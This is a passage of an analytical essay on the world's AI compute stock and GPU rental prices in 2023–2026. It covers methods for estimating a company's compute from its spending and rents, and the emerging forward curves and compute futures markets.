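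Counting data centres one at a time avoids relying on company accounts, but gives only a minimum. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the sites in its database held 5.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, about a quarter of the world's 20.2 million.

Sales figures also show little about where chips end up. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That uncertainty is small relative to the world total but large for China, where the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

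### How much compute there is

The quarterly medians that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents shipped by the end of 2023, 6.9 million by the end of 2024 and 16.5 million by September 2025. The later Trainium2 correction would lower the last figure by roughly half a million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which puts it at about 21 million by December.

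The quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, from roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 530,000 a year later. Since 2024 they have grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are too weak to distinguish from chance or from the usual lull before a new chip generation. Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by July 2026.

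Growth rates for the whole period depend heavily on whether they include 2023. The January data gave a trend of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (range 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI's newest figure, published on 18 November 2026, is 2.6-fold in a year.

If that year ended in September 2026, the total then was about 43 million H100-equivalents. If quarterly additions instead grew 2.5-fold a year from the third quarter of 2025, the total would be about 45 million. The two estimates share most of their data, so their agreement shows only that Epoch AI's growth figures are consistent with each other.

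### The price of an H100 hour since 2023

Rental price data are sparser for the early years. Silicon Data's daily index dates from May 2025. SemiAnalysis has tracked contract rents for its clients since 2023, but it made its one-year H100 series public only in spring 2026.

The usual figure for the peak GPU rental price during the shortage is $8 an hour, in early 2024. A column on compute futures in Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, gives this figure and reports a fall to less than $2 in late 2025, but it cites no index for either number. BCG's figures are almost identical and may come from the same source.

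The $8 price was probably for a scarce on-demand hour, not what large customers paid. SemiAnalysis heard that customers were renewing H100 contracts at their old rates in early 2026, and those contracts date from about when the price was $8. Unless the old rates were far above the $2.00 to $2.70 of a new one-year contract, some customers who signed during the first shortage were paying less than $3 when the headline price was $8. Contract rents still fell afterwards, to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, but from a peak much lower than $8.

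The rise since then is better documented, although its size differs between indices. SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price had reached $2.35 by March 2026, and Silicon Data's neocloud index was close to $3 in early August.

By early October, Silicon Data's H100 price was back down to $2.77, according to Al Bayan. Silicon Data's B200 price had risen from about $5.30 in June to $5.86. The two prices would diverge in this way if newer chips were arriving and customers were leaving the H100 for them, but two months of mild decline in the H100 price is limited evidence.

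### The two records together

The table combines Epoch AI's counts, including the two extrapolations above, with the H100 rent nearest to each date.

| Date | AI compute shipped since 2022 (million H100-equivalents) | H100 rent per hour | Origin of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | About $8 (early 2024) | Al Bayan, no index named |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | No daily index yet | |
| September 2025 | 16.5 | $1.70 (October) | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
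| End of 2025 | About 21 | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Silicon Data, neoclouds |
| September 2026 | About 43 | $2.77 (early October) | Silicon Data |

Compute grew about thirteenfold between the first and fourth rows, while the rent fell by roughly three-quarters. Compute then doubled in nine months, and the rent rose by about 40%. The rents in the table come from different kinds of rental, so the sizes of the rent changes are approximate. There is little doubt about their direction, because contract and posted prices both fell before late 2025, and SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all recorded increases afterward.

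In 2026, rents rose by 40% while the world's compute doubled. Until then, rents had fallen by about a third with each doubling of compute. An analyst who had fitted a curve to the data up to the end of 2025, and used it to estimate compute from rents, would have concluded that the world's compute had nearly halved.

Rents don't move consistently with the growth rate of compute either. Compute grew fastest in 2023, when H100s were scarce and expensive. It grew fourfold in 2024 as rents fell, threefold in 2025 as rents reached their low, and 2.6-fold in the year when rents rose. From 2024 onwards, slower growth coincided with rising rents, but 2023 doesn't fit this pattern. There is no theoretical reason to expect a fixed relation, since rents also depend on demand.

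### What customers wanted in each period

ChatGPT set off a rush for hardware that led to the first shortage. GPT-4 added to the demand in March 2023, and nearly all buyers wanted the H100. According to Al Bayan's column, the bottleneck in the chip supply chain was worst in early 2024.

Rents fell once deliveries caught up with demand. In the third quarter of 2024 Nvidia shipped almost 800,000 H100s and H200s, three times as many as a year earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, before late 2025 operators had plenty of chips, demand was only starting to speed up, and neoclouds undercut each other to keep their machines busy. Neoclouds also expected to lose customers to Blackwell, so renting out an H100 at a low price was better than waiting for a higher one. Most observers thought H100 rents would keep falling steeply.

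GPU rental prices rose even as Blackwell chips arrived in volume. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to several kinds of demand that grew at once. Companies adopted open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, which they can run on rented chips. Image and video generators used large numbers of tokens, and AI agents that carry out long tasks used even more. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in a quarter, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion. AI developers also spent newly raised money on chips.

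Anthropic and OpenAI are the two largest renters of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the world's compute is growing.

Supply could not keep up with demand. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the pace of building in 2026, because demand has exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts and new factories take years. Epoch AI thinks the tightest bottleneck in late 2025 was perhaps the fast memory that sits next to the processor. In the 2023 shortage, buyers were waiting for one new chip, but in 2026 almost every part of the supply chain was at capacity, and even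 old chips gained value.

### Compute that has no rental price

An H100 index also covers a smaller share of the world's compute every year. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the H100 and H200 made up about two-thirds of the H100-equivalents that chipmakers shipped in the third quarter of 2023. Two years later they made up about 3%. Nvidia had by then sold 4.3 million of them, a quarter of the compute shipped since 2022. If total shipments had reached about 43 million H100-equivalents by September 2026, the two chips made up a tenth of them.

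Adding indices for Blackwell chips fills most of the gap for Nvidia, which had about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Few rental prices are available for the remaining third. SemiAnalysis tracks rents for nine chip types, all made by Nvidia or AMD. Google and Amazon rent out their own TPU and Trainium chips through their clouds, but the largest deals are private.

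TPUs are the biggest omission from GPU rental price indices. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with combined computing power of 2 million H100-equivalents. Computing power shipped doubled from the previous quarter while the number of chips rose only 65%, because Google was moving to faster models. If worldwide additions of AI compute stayed on trend, they came to a little under 10 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and TPUs made up about a fifth.

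A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, Google received nearly the same number of TPUs, about 780,000, but they were worth only 0.8 million H100-equivalents. A count of chips would have shown hardly any growth in Google's compute, and a rental index of Nvidia chips would have shown none. The two figures come from different editions of Epoch AI's data, so later revisions may account for part of the change.

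Other companies are following Google. On Broadcom's earnings call for its second quarter, in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Hock Tan listed these commitments:

- Anthropic will get access to another 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027.
- OpenAI will deploy 1.3 gigawatts of its own chip in 2027, as part of 10 gigawatts planned by 2029.
- Meta expects to deploy 3 gigawatts of its own chips by the end of 2028.

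The figures total 9.3 gigawatts, excluding OpenAI's plans beyond 2027. If they refer to whole data centres, they equal more than 40% of the power needed by all the AI chips shipped up to September 2025. Companies sometimes miss such targets, and Tan has good reason to emphasise them.

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeno, has begun shipping. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes Tan as saying that it can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. This claim comes from the seller, and no outside test supports it.

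Custom chips also affect the rents of the chips that do have an index. Suppose OpenAI installs enough Jalapenos to let its lease on 100,000 B200s run out. The B200s go back on the market and their rent falls, although the world has more compute than before. An analyst who watched only the B200 index could mistake this for weaker demand for AI. Conversely, if deliveries of a custom chip are late, its intended owner may rent Nvidia chips in the meantime and push up their price.

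### Did rising rents come before new building?

Rents might still be useful as an early signal if they rise before a wave of construction and fall before a slowdown. Forecasting would also require the lag between rents and construction to be roughly the same each time.

The first cycle seems to support the idea that high rents lead to more installed compute later. Rents peaked in early 2024, and quarterly additions then rose from about 0.9 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of that year to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. Neoclouds that had seen rents of $8 an hour may well have ordered the chips that arrived a year later.

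Additions to installed compute grew faster before rental prices peaked than after, sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since. They kept growing through 2025, even though rents had been falling for more than a year, which suggested a slowdown. The largest data centres also grew while rents fell. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to about 300,000 in June 2025.

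The largest GPU buyers probably don't base their purchases on rental prices. Bogaart and colleagues report that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, in line with an earlier projection by Epoch AI. Extending the spending trend would have produced good forecasts in these years. H100 rental prices would have added little, and would have given a false alarm in 2025.

The rise in rents in 2026 is too recent to show whether higher rents lead to more installed compute. Given the lead times for Blackwell servers that spring, chips ordered because of the higher rents could not have reached data centres before the summer, and would have arrived much later if factories had no spare capacity. Epoch AI's figures for additions, published at the end of October, show no acceleration. Broadcom's big quarter is not good evidence of a response to rents, because Google must have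 designed the new TPUs well before H100 rents began to rise.

If there is a lag, it was longer than the few months of data available. Higher server prices discouraged some operators from building that winter, which also makes it harder to know which direction to expect.

Rents gave a month or two of warning before GPUs became scarce. The one-year price passed $2 in late January 2026, while customers were taking up most of the remaining spare capacity, and by March it was nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. Few outsiders could use this warning, because SemiAnalysis did not publish the series until the shortage was at its height. Silicon Data's subscribers could have seen the H100's rent rise by 10% between December and January, but they could not have told from that number alone whether it was an ordinary fluctuation.

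This evidence rests on two turning points in rental prices, the peak of early 2024 and the low of October 2025, and the figure for the peak doesn't come from a named index. The dip in H100 rental prices since August 2026 may turn out to be a third. Tossing a coin after each turning point to predict whether building would speed up or slow down would be right both times in one case out of four. Five correct predictions in a row would lower the probability of succeeding by luck to 1 in 32. The two turning points came about 20 months apart, and at that pace the fifth would arrive in late 2030.

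## Estimating compute by dividing spending by a rental price

An analyst can learn little about the world's stock of chips from a rental price alone. If the analyst also knows what one company spends, the price gives an estimate of how many chips that company rents:

chips running all year = yearly spending ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760 hours)

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year renting H100s. At $2.60 an hour, Silicon Data's neocloud price for June 2026, it gets 3.85 billion GPU-hours, or about 439,000 chips running all year. At $7.40, Silicon Data's hyperscaler price for the same month, it gets about 154,000 chips, a 2.8-fold difference.

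Conversely, multiplying GPU-hours by the rental price gives the cost of training a model. A run that uses 10,000 H100s for 90 days takes 21.6 million GPU-hours, which cost $56 million at the lower price and $160 million at the higher one. The difference also matters for laws that set their thresholds in dollars.

According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), AI developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so researchers often estimate their compute from spending or electrical power.

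### Cotra's price of computation

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra drafted a report on when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The essay *Transformative AI and Compute* describes Cotra's forecast as the product of three factors: how much computation a dollar buys, how many dollars an organisation will spend on one training run, and how much algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed.

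Cloud rents can supply the first factor. The essay calls them a useful proxy for the price of computation because they cover hardware, energy and the seller's profit in one figure. The conversion is

operations per dollar = peak operations per second × 3,600 × utilisation ÷ hourly price

Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one-third, since chips rarely reach their peak speed on real work. At that utilisation, an H100 rented at $2.60 an hour delivers about 920 quadrillion 8-bit operations per dollar, and one rented at $7.40 delivers about 320 quadrillion.

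An error of that size matters less in a forecast that covers decades. Cotra expected the computation a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, levelling off by 2100 after a millionfold improvement. On that path, a starting price 2.8 times too high delays the result by 3.8 years. Cotra also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, which cuts the delay to about two years. Rising spending shortens it further.

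The assumed trend is a problem for shorter forecasts. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the price of a given amount of computation falls by about 24% a year, but Ornn's H100 price rose by 35% between January and October 2026.

### How the 2024 study of training costs chose its price

A historical estimate needs the price that a particular developer paid at a particular time. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, collected 90 cloud rental prices from 2015 to 2023 and set rules for choosing among them:

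- The seller was the cloud company the developer most likely used, such as Google Cloud for Google's labs and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI.
- The date was the model's publication date minus the training time and another two months for preparation. If the team didn't know the training time, it used the typical figure of 33 days.
- The rate was the one for a three-year commitment, even if the developer had probably committed for less.

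The team based the third rule on quotes it requested from cloud companies. It found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the published ones, and judged that the three-year rate was closest on average to what a developer would be offered. Where the database had no exact match, the team used a price from a nearby date or a similar chip.

For comparison, Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs from hardware. They added up the price of chips, servers and networking, calculated how much of that value the equipment lost during each training run, and added electricity. The cloud estimates were about twice as high on average, even with the three-year discount. They had expected this because the largest developers own their hardware or rent it under private agreements that cost less than any published rate. They recommend the hardware method for the largest models where the data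 allow it.

The two methods gave nearly the same growth rate, since an error by a constant factor does not affect it. Training costs have risen 2.5-fold a year since 2016 when estimated from cloud prices and 2.4-fold when estimated from hardware costs.

Cottier and colleagues could compare both estimates with developers' reports for two models. BLOOM, an open language model, took 1.16 million hours on A100 chips. The cloud method put the cost at $1.99 million and the hardware method at $0.8 million. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which implies a cost of about $1.2 million, so the cloud estimate was about 65% too high and the hardware estimate a third too low. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training logbook lists a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate was $1.5 million, 25% too low, and the hardware estimate was $0.7 million. Two models are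 too few to show which method is better, but they suggest that an estimate based on a carefully chosen rental price can still be wrong by a quarter to two-thirds.

### A check against OpenAI's power

Errors in an estimate for a whole company are easier to judge when the company has disclosed something about its capacity. OpenAI has published the power of the data centres it uses, and journalists have reported that its cloud spending was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It owned little compute in 2024, so its cloud bill covered nearly all the compute it used that year.

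Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on power and the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. Its estimate based on spending and GPU-hour prices was 1.64 million, 6% less. For the end of 2024, the spending method gave 506,000, 32% more than the power method's 384,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Errors cancelled over the eight years of training costs that Cottier and colleagues studied, but they may not do so over a single year.

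The power-based figures are also estimates, but Epoch AI prefers them because the spending method needs an extra step. A year's spending gives the average amount of compute over that year, and a fast-growing company has far more in December than in January. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly by a factor of 2.4 during 2025, it was paying about $24.5 billion a year by the end of December.

The table divides that $24.5 billion by four prices and compares the results with the power-based estimate.

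| H100 price per hour | Kind of rental | Implied compute, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Difference from power-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.45 | Three-year contracts, August 2025 | 1.92 | +11% |
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | 1.64 | −6% |
| $2.00 | Silicon Data's neocloud index, January 2026 | 1.40 | −20% |
| $7.40 | Silicon Data's hyperscaler index, June 2026 | 0.38 | −78% |

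The first price is the midpoint of the $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour that Epoch AI derives from SemiAnalysis' survey of three-year rents. Contract prices work well for OpenAI, which mostly signs long contracts. The neocloud index gives a tolerable estimate, partly because rents were close to their low that winter. OpenAI rented much of its compute from Microsoft, a hyperscaler, but dividing by the hyperscaler index leaves out more than three-quarters of OpenAI's compute.

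### A check against a disclosed contract

SpaceX rents out part of the Colossus data centres, and the terms of one deal include both the fee and the number of chips, which allows a test from the seller's side. According to Epoch AI, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. That comes to about $11.50 per GPU-hour.

The chips are presumably Blackwells, so an analyst who knew only the fee would probably divide it by Silicon Data's B200 price, which was $5.86 in early October. That gives 215,000 chips, nearly twice the true number. Dividing by the H100 price of $2.77 instead gives 455,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI counts the actual chips as roughly 280,000.

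The error is in the opposite direction to the one Cottier and colleagues found, because they expected large developers to pay less than published prices, but Google agreed to pay about double the index. Google may have paid extra to get chips quickly, since new Blackwell systems were hard to get, and the fee may cover more than the chips. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is also paying a large premium for its share of Colossus.

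### Which price suits which spender

No single index works for every customer.

| Spender | Price to divide by | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer with multi-year contracts | Contract price at the date of signing | Urgent deals can cost far more |
| Start-up renting servers for weeks or months | Neocloud index, from transactions if possible | Posted prices are higher than negotiated ones |
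| Business that rents from its usual hyperscaler | Hyperscaler price, less a discount | The discount is private |
| Researcher using interruptible machines | Marketplace spot price | Lost work after interruptions |
| Company that owns its chips | None: hardware cost spread over the chips' life, plus running costs | Accounts rarely separate AI hardware |

Old contracts cause errors even when the analyst has chosen the right kind of price. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, half of it on H100 contracts signed at $1.70 an hour and half on new ones at $2.60. It rents about 555,000 chips, but dividing the whole bill by $2.60 gives 439,000. When rents are falling, the estimate is too high instead. For a customer still paying $3 in October 2025, when new one-year contracts cost $1.70, it would have been 76% too high.

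The same problem affects forecasts for 2026. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 total. Epoch AI reasons that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple if newer chips do more work per dollar. But Epoch AI also estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May. If OpenAI's old contracts keep their rates and its new ones cost 30% more for the same computing, $50 billion buys about 2.7 times as much compute as the company had on average in 2025. Whether capacity more than triples depends on whether the gains from newer chips outweigh the higher prices, which may differ between chips.

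Dividing a whole cloud bill by the rental price of the chips alone overstates the number of chips when the bill also covers storage, data transfer and support. If those services make up 15% of the bill, the estimate is about 18% too high.

Companies can also differ in what they report as compute spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Anthropic pays for the compute this takes. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and received a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that such differences can change a developer's total by 10–25%.

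The method doesn't work for companies that own their chips. $10 billion would buy about 247,000 H100s at the price Hashrate Index found for new servers, and the owner could run them for years. Dividing the purchase price by a yearly rent would treat the chips as if they lasted only one year.

Dividing spending by a rental price is hard to do for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion for 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research, but this includes salaries, data and some legal and philanthropic costs. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, mainly uses Google's own TPUs and pays no cloud company a profit, so Epoch AI puts DeepMind's compute cost at less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour. If half of the $16.8 billion went on compute, that price would imply more than a million H100-equivalents for research alone, which Epoch AI considers perhaps too high. At a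 neocloud price of $2, the same money would imply about half as many. Epoch AI doesn't use either figure in its main estimate for DeepMind.

### Anthropic's compute

Epoch AI had no public power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it estimated Anthropic's compute from spending. The news site The Information had reported cloud bills of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimated from those totals that Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of $3.58 billion at the end of 2024.

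Epoch AI chose a price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, with a range of about $1.50 to $2.50. One-year H100 contracts had fallen from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper TPU and Trainium chips, but its bill may have included other costs. The calculation is

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100-equivalents

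The 90% range runs from 145,000 to 298,000. An analyst who had used the often-quoted peak rent of $8 would have got about 51,000.

The method does worse for Anthropic a year later than it did for OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's. If both companies paid the same price for computing and their spending grew at similar rates during the year, Anthropic had about 0.73 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.19 million, based on a power figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which taekim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI wrote the memo to show that Anthropic had less capacity, so it had little reason to exaggerate Anthropic's figure.

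The two estimates would agree if Anthropic had paid about 40% less than OpenAI for the same amount of computing. Cheaper custom chips could explain part of that difference. Epoch AI also suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, when it had little effect on the annual bill, or that the power figure and the bill may cover different things.

The latest spending figure gives only a rough estimate of Anthropic's compute in 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. Up to $15 billion of that is for its Colossus contract, so a single market price would be wrong for more than a third of the spending. The remaining $25 billion would rent about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at $1.30 an hour, the low end of prices for three-year rentals in August 2025, or 1.1 million at $2.60. Colossus 1 adds about 0.28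 million, for a total of 1.4 to 2.5 million, plus whatever Anthropic uses at Colossus 2.

OpenAI's memo forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At the computing power per watt that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's 2025 fleet, this equals 2.6 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. If Anthropic's compute grew fourfold a year from mid-August, in line with its spending, the spending-based estimate of 1.4 to 2.5 million would reach 2.3 to 4.2 million by the end of the year. The memo's range falls within this one, but the upper end of the spending-based range is 1.8 times the lower end, entirely because of the choice between rental prices of $1.30 and $2.60.

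## Forecasts from forward curves and futures, and the regulator's doubts

To convert an AI company's planned spending for 2028 into a number of chips, a forecaster needs a rental price for 2028. One source is a forward curve, which lists today's prices for capacity to be used at a series of future dates. Companies that buy oil, gas or electricity consult such curves when they plan. In 2026, Silicon Data and the prediction market Kalshi both built curves for GPU rents. Several exchanges also want to offer GPU rental futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a later date, and regular trading in them would produce another curve. By early December, the American regulator had still not let CME, the exchange furthest along, start trading them.

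### A curve from rental contracts

Silicon Data launched its forward curve for the A100, H100 and B200 in April 2026, and it extends 36 months ahead. The firm derives a price for each future period from the hourly cost of reserving a chip for different lengths of time.

Suppose a one-year contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.30. One customer signs for two years. Another signs for one year and will have to rent again for the second. They pay the same in total if

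2 × $2.30 = $2.40 + second-year price

so the implied price for the second year is $2.20. For any year n, with r(n) as the hourly rate on an n-year contract,

implied price in year n = n × r(n) − (n − 1) × r(n − 1)

If a three-year contract costs $2.25, the implied price for the third year is $6.75 − $4.60, or $2.15. A stricter calculation allows for interest, because a dollar paid in the second year costs the customer less than a dollar paid in the first. At 10% a year, interest lowers the second-year price only from $2.20 to $2.19.

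Errors in the contract rates matter much more. If the true three-year rate is $2.30 instead of $2.25, the third-year price is $2.30 instead of $2.15, so a 5-cent error in the rate causes a 15-cent error in the price. Long contracts also have the least public price data.

Contract prices from 2025 allow a rough test of such a curve, although nobody published one at the time. The three-year rent of about $1.45 in August 2025 and the one-year rent of $1.70 in October imply an average of $1.33 for the second and third years:

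(3 × $1.45 − $1.70) ÷ 2 = $1.33

The second year began in autumn 2026, when Silicon Data's H100 index was $2.77, about twice the implied price. The comparison is imperfect because the two rates come from different months, the three-year figure covers more than the H100, and rents may fall a long way before the third year ends in 2028. Part of the gap is the usual discount for a long commitment. Even so, customers and sellers who signed contracts in 2025 don't seem to have expected the shortage of 2026.

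### A curve from event contracts

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents suggests that traders see a chance of about 70%. According to The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power*, the exchange uses an algorithm to combine weekly and monthly contracts on compute prices, up to a year ahead, into one curve.

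A simple version of the calculation uses four contracts that pay out if the H100's rent next December is above $2.00, $2.50, $3.00 and $3.50 respectively. If they trade at 95, 70, 35 and 10 cents, the differences between successive prices give the chance that the rent will fall in each band.

| Rent in December | Chance | Assumed average rent within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2.00 | 5% | $1.75 |
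| $2.00 to $2.50 | 25% | $2.25 |
| $2.50 to $3.00 | 35% | $2.75 |
| $3.00 to $3.50 | 25% | $3.25 |
| Above $3.50 | 10% | $3.75 |

Weighting each average by its chance gives an expected rent of $2.80. The average for the top band is uncertain because no contract sets an upper limit on that band. If that average were $5.00, the expected rent would be about $2.93.

Event contracts show how uncertain traders are, which a curve from rental contracts cannot. In this example, traders see a one-in-ten chance of a rent above $3.50, and someone planning for a shortage may care more about that than about the average. But Kalshi's curve covers only a third of the period that Silicon Data's does. Its prices can also be unreliable when few people trade a contract, because a small order can move the price.

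### Why a forward price is not a plain forecast

Silicon Data describes its implied forward rates as the market's expectations for future on-demand prices. That goes too far, because a forward price also includes whatever one side pays the other to take on risk:

forward price = expected price + premium

The premium can be positive or negative. A neocloud that borrowed to buy chips needs steady income to repay its lenders, so it may agree now to rent them out next year for $2.20 even if it expects the price to be $2.40. The forward price is then $2.20, although nobody expects rents to fall. If customers are more worried than sellers, they will pay more than the price they expect. Silicon Data's figures from spring 2026 suggest that customers were worried, since some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental. The firm concluded that buyers cared more about guaranteed access to chips than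 about saving money.

A rental contract gives the customer the use of a chip, but most of the planned futures would settle in cash. A company worried about being unable to rent chips can therefore protect itself with a rental contract, but not with cash-settled futures. During a shortage, forward prices from rental contracts should be higher than the prices of cash-settled futures for the same chip and date. The gap would measure how much extra customers will pay for guaranteed supply. It would be a useful new indicator of scarcity because on-demand list prices can stay flat while chips sell out. Analysts could calculate it only after futures had traded actively for some time, and only from indices that cover the same kind of rental.

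Forward prices for GPU-hours behave differently from those for oil because GPU-hours cannot be stored. When oil for delivery next year is much more expensive than oil today, traders buy it now, store it and sell it later, which narrows the gap. They cannot do this with GPU-hours, because an unused hour is lost. The same is true of electricity, and its price for next summer can be far above or below today's. A forward GPU price therefore depends more on what traders expect and less on the cost of storage.

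Chip ageing also distorts the curve. An H100 loses value as better chips arrive, so a fall in its price does not necessarily mean that traders expect compute to become more plentiful. In the example, the H100's price falls by about 8%, from $2.40 to $2.20. If ageing alone would cut its rent by 15% a year, this smaller fall means that traders expect computing in general to cost about 8% more. This estimate depends on the assumed rate of ageing. At 9% a year, the low end of what used-server prices suggest, the expected price of computing barely changes. At 25%, it rises by 22%.

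### What forward prices could add

The most useful comparison is probably between a new chip's forward price and the cost of owning it. The B200 rented for $5.86 an hour in Silicon Data's index in early October 2026. Suppose owning one costs $4 an hour over its life. If the forward curve falls to $4 within a year, traders expect factories to catch up with demand. If it stays near $5.86 for three years, they expect the shortage to last or are willing to pay for protection in case it does.

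Forward prices would also react to news within hours, while estimates of chip sales arrive months late. If the forward price of a B200 hour for 2028 jumped on the day a chip factory announced a delay, an analyst could reasonably attribute the jump to supply. But on most days several things happen at once, and the price change alone does not show whether traders have revised their expectations of supply or demand.

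Forward prices, like current rents, depend on demand relative to capacity, so they contain no direct information about capacity itself. If next year's price is 20% above today's, traders expect demand to outgrow capacity by about 10%, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. That could happen whether capacity doubles or grows fivefold. An analyst with a separate forecast of chip production could use the curve to estimate how fast demand will grow.

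The number of futures contracts that traders hold, which exchanges publish every day, would not measure capacity either, because a cash-settled contract does not have to be backed by a chip. At one chip-month per contract, two hedge funds could trade 100,000 chip-months with each other even if neither owned a GPU.

### The contracts

CME Group (2026), the largest American futures exchange, announced in May that it would offer compute futures based on Silicon Data's indices of on-demand rents. In August, CME Group (2026) set a start date of 5 October. One contract would cover the H100 and another the B200. Each represents a month's rent (730 hours) for a single chip, with expiry dates up to 36 months ahead.

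A start-up that will need 1,000 H100s for one month next summer could buy 1,000 contracts at, say, $2.60 an hour. If the index stands at $2.90 that month, each contract pays 730 hours × $0.30, or $219. The total of $219,000 covers the increase in the start-up's rent if its supplier has also raised prices by 30 cents, but only half the increase if the supplier has raised them by 60 cents. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* likewise says that the hedge can be imperfect when a buyer's chips, location or contract terms differ from those in the index. AWS customers would get little protection, because AWS's posted price seldom moves with neocloud rents.

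Other exchanges chose other indices. Days after CME's first announcement, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, said it would offer futures on Ornn's Compute Price Index. *Can't Get Enough Compute* (2026), an article from GARP, an association of risk managers, quotes an ICE executive as saying that the market desperately needed an accepted price. Nodal Exchange, best known for electricity futures, announced in September that it would use Compute Desk's indices.

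In January, Architect Financial Technologies (2026), which runs trading platforms, announced perpetual futures on Ornn's GPU indices and on memory chips for AX, its exchange in Bermuda, subject to approval there. Buyers and sellers of perpetual futures usually make regular payments to each other that keep the price close to the index. Because these contracts have no expiry dates, they cannot produce a forward curve, however much people trade them.

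The European Union got its first compute futures on 3 December 2026. Compute Desk (2026) announced them together with Perpetuals.com, which supplies the trading technology. The venue's operator, PM MTF, holds a licence from the securities regulator in Cyprus and admits only professional traders. The four contracts, for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, expire quarterly and settle in dollars.

Compute Desk says it builds its indices from verified private deals for large amounts of reserved capacity. The companion announcement, *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), describes using a mixture of verified deals and published neocloud prices to estimate the American rent for one year of reserved capacity. The difference could matter, because at Compute Desk's B200 prices from April, an index that gave undiscounted list prices a weight of one quarter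 would be 9% above the price in private deals.

A curve from these contracts would also cover a different period from CME's. A CME contract for December 2027 would refer to on-demand rent in that month, while a Compute Desk contract expiring that month refers to the price at expiry of a year's rental, which would run through most of 2028.

| Exchange | Index | Rents that the index covers | Status in early December 2026 |
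|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | On-demand | Under review in the United States |
| ICE | Ornn | Completed rentals | Planned |
| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk | One-year reserved | Planned |
| Architect, US exchange | Compute Desk | One-year reserved | Planned |
| Architect, Bermuda exchange | Ornn | Daily rents, no expiry date | Announced in January |
| PM MTF, Cyprus | Compute Desk | One-year reserved | Open since 3 December |

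### The regulator's questions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. An American exchange can list a new contract either by certifying that it complies with the law or by asking the CFTC for approval, but either way the contract must not be easy to manipulate. For a cash-settled contract, the CFTC's guidance calls for a settlement price that is reliable, public and timely, and that comes from a market with enough trading that nobody can easily distort it.

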